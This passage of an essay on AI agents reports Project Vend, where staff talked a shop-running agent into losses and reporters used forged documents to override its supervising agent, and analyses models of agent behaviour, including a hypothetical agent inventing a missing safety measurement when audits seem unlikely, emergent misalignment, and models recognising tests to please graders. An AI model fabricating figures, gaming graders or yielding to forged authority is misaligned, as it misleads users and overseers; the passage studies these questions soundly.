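Outside training, an agent may meet people who profit from its weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend. An agent named Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Employees quickly found that they could talk it into discounts. It gave some things away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The business started with about \$1,000 and ended with less than \$800.

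One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when about 99% of its customers were staff. Unless the discount brought in extra sales, it was costing the shop about a quarter of its revenue. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discounts, but was offering them again within days. It had recognized the mistake, but nothing made the correction last. A card dealer remembers a bad trade, but Claudius's conversations with customers didn't change the model's weights.

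For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs, and added another agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weekly losses became rare. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to required procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters used forged documents to convince the agents that the board had suspended the executive's authority. The shop gave away nearly everything and lost more than \$1,000.

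So exploitation did lead to improvement, but mostly because the makers intervened, which is the second of Grace's three routes. Hardly any of the losses required circular preferences. A shopkeeper with perfectly coherent preferences would also have lost money if he believed the forged documents.

### Four models of an agent

We can explain much of this behavior without a utility function. Suppose an agent trained mostly on programming tasks with automatic tests now has to write a safety report on a bridge. One measurement is missing, the deadline is close, and there is no sign that anyone will check the figures. It can report the gap or invent a number. Four models of the agent lead to different predictions:

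| Model of the agent | Prediction | What should change its behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-triggered habits | It does whatever it learned to do in the training task this most resembles | Surface details, such as the file format |
| Simulated character | It does what the sort of engineer it has learned to portray would do | The role it is given, or hints about its character |
| Reward seeker | It looks for signs of how the report will be scored, and invents a number if that seems likely to score better | Beliefs about the grader |
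| Expected-utility maximizer | It weighs the value of a complete report against the chance and cost of being caught | The odds and the stakes |

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes a vocabulary for the first model. A cognitive pattern is a computation that certain contexts activate and that influences an agent's actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot grab trash whenever trash appears near the center of its view. An agent made of such patterns is like the gray-sky walker, but with thousands of rules instead of one, and it needn't have any goal that covers all of them.

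Cases where narrow training has broad effects support the character model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. We wouldn't expect this if the model had learned only a collection of narrow habits, but it makes sense if it had learned what kind of character it was playing. OpenAI found the reverse effect when it mixed a small amount of training in beneficial traits into a larger program. The model became more truthful and open to correction, even in areas the training hadn't covered. However, a reward seeker might do the same if it concluded that graders like honesty.

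The case for expecting a reward seeker rests partly on simplicity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training might favor a single goal for all contexts because it reinforces that goal everywhere. A model that seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal needs an extra step of reasoning, which might weaken if it goes unused in training. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that current models' misbehavior increasingly resembles an effort to score well, but calls it "still somewhat incoherent".

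A reward seeker can itself be an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is its score. What the maximizer model adds is a prediction about quantities. Suppose an agent gains 1 by inventing the number if nobody audits the report, loses 4 if somebody does, and gets 0 for admitting the gap. With an audit probability of $q$, it should invent the number if

$$(1-q)-4q>0$$

so it should become honest once $q$ passes 20%. If we then double the penalty, the switch should come at about 11%. An experimenter could estimate the first threshold and use it to predict the second. An agent that runs on habits might not respond to $q$ at all, and one playing an honest engineer would report the gap even at $q=0$.

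More than one of these models may be true of the same agent. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of an AI model in a particular kind of situation. They think an AI model might reason about graders when writing code but rely on rules of thumb in conversation. A forecaster would then have to know which kind of situation the bridge report falls under.

### Where the human analogy breaks

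People's experience with markets is a limited guide to AI agents, because the pressures on an agent work differently. Developers can remove a bad habit in weeks by retraining a model, or introduce one without noticing. They can also build a larger version, which has no counterpart in psychology. It made sense to rerun experiments from 1972 in 2020 because undergraduates were still much the same, but a finding about how GPT-4 handles ciphers was partly out of date within about a year.

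Copying may strengthen the pressure toward coherence. A trick that takes one dollar from one shopper isn't worth much, but a trick that takes one dollar from each of a million copies of an agent is worth finding, and the agent's developer has a million-dollar reason to fix it. Copies also share the same errors, so those errors don't cancel out as they might in a crowd of different people. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the further point that when agents are copied and selected by their behavior, the copies that survive needn't be the ones we would choose. How they settle conflicts between goals comes to depend on what their environment rewards, so selection favors good conduct only if the environment rewards it.

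Tools change which errors an agent is likely to make. An agent that can run code can leave the Bayesian arithmetic to a program, as Edwards wanted military commanders to do. It should then rarely make mistakes in combining evidence (misaggregation), but it can still give the program the wrong numbers.

Language models have also learned from human writing, including the psychology literature. A model's wrong answer to the Linda problem, if it is the usual one, may come from a mental process it shares with people or just from repeating what people say, and a right answer may come from correct reasoning or from recall of a textbook. Because of this ambiguity, Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles similar to the classic ones, but this only partly solves the problem because the type of gamble is still familiar.

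Human subjects also guess what an experiment is about, but a model may have had extensive training in situations where guessing the grader's criteria earned it reward. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. In another, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so, though its choice alone would suggest loyalty to users.
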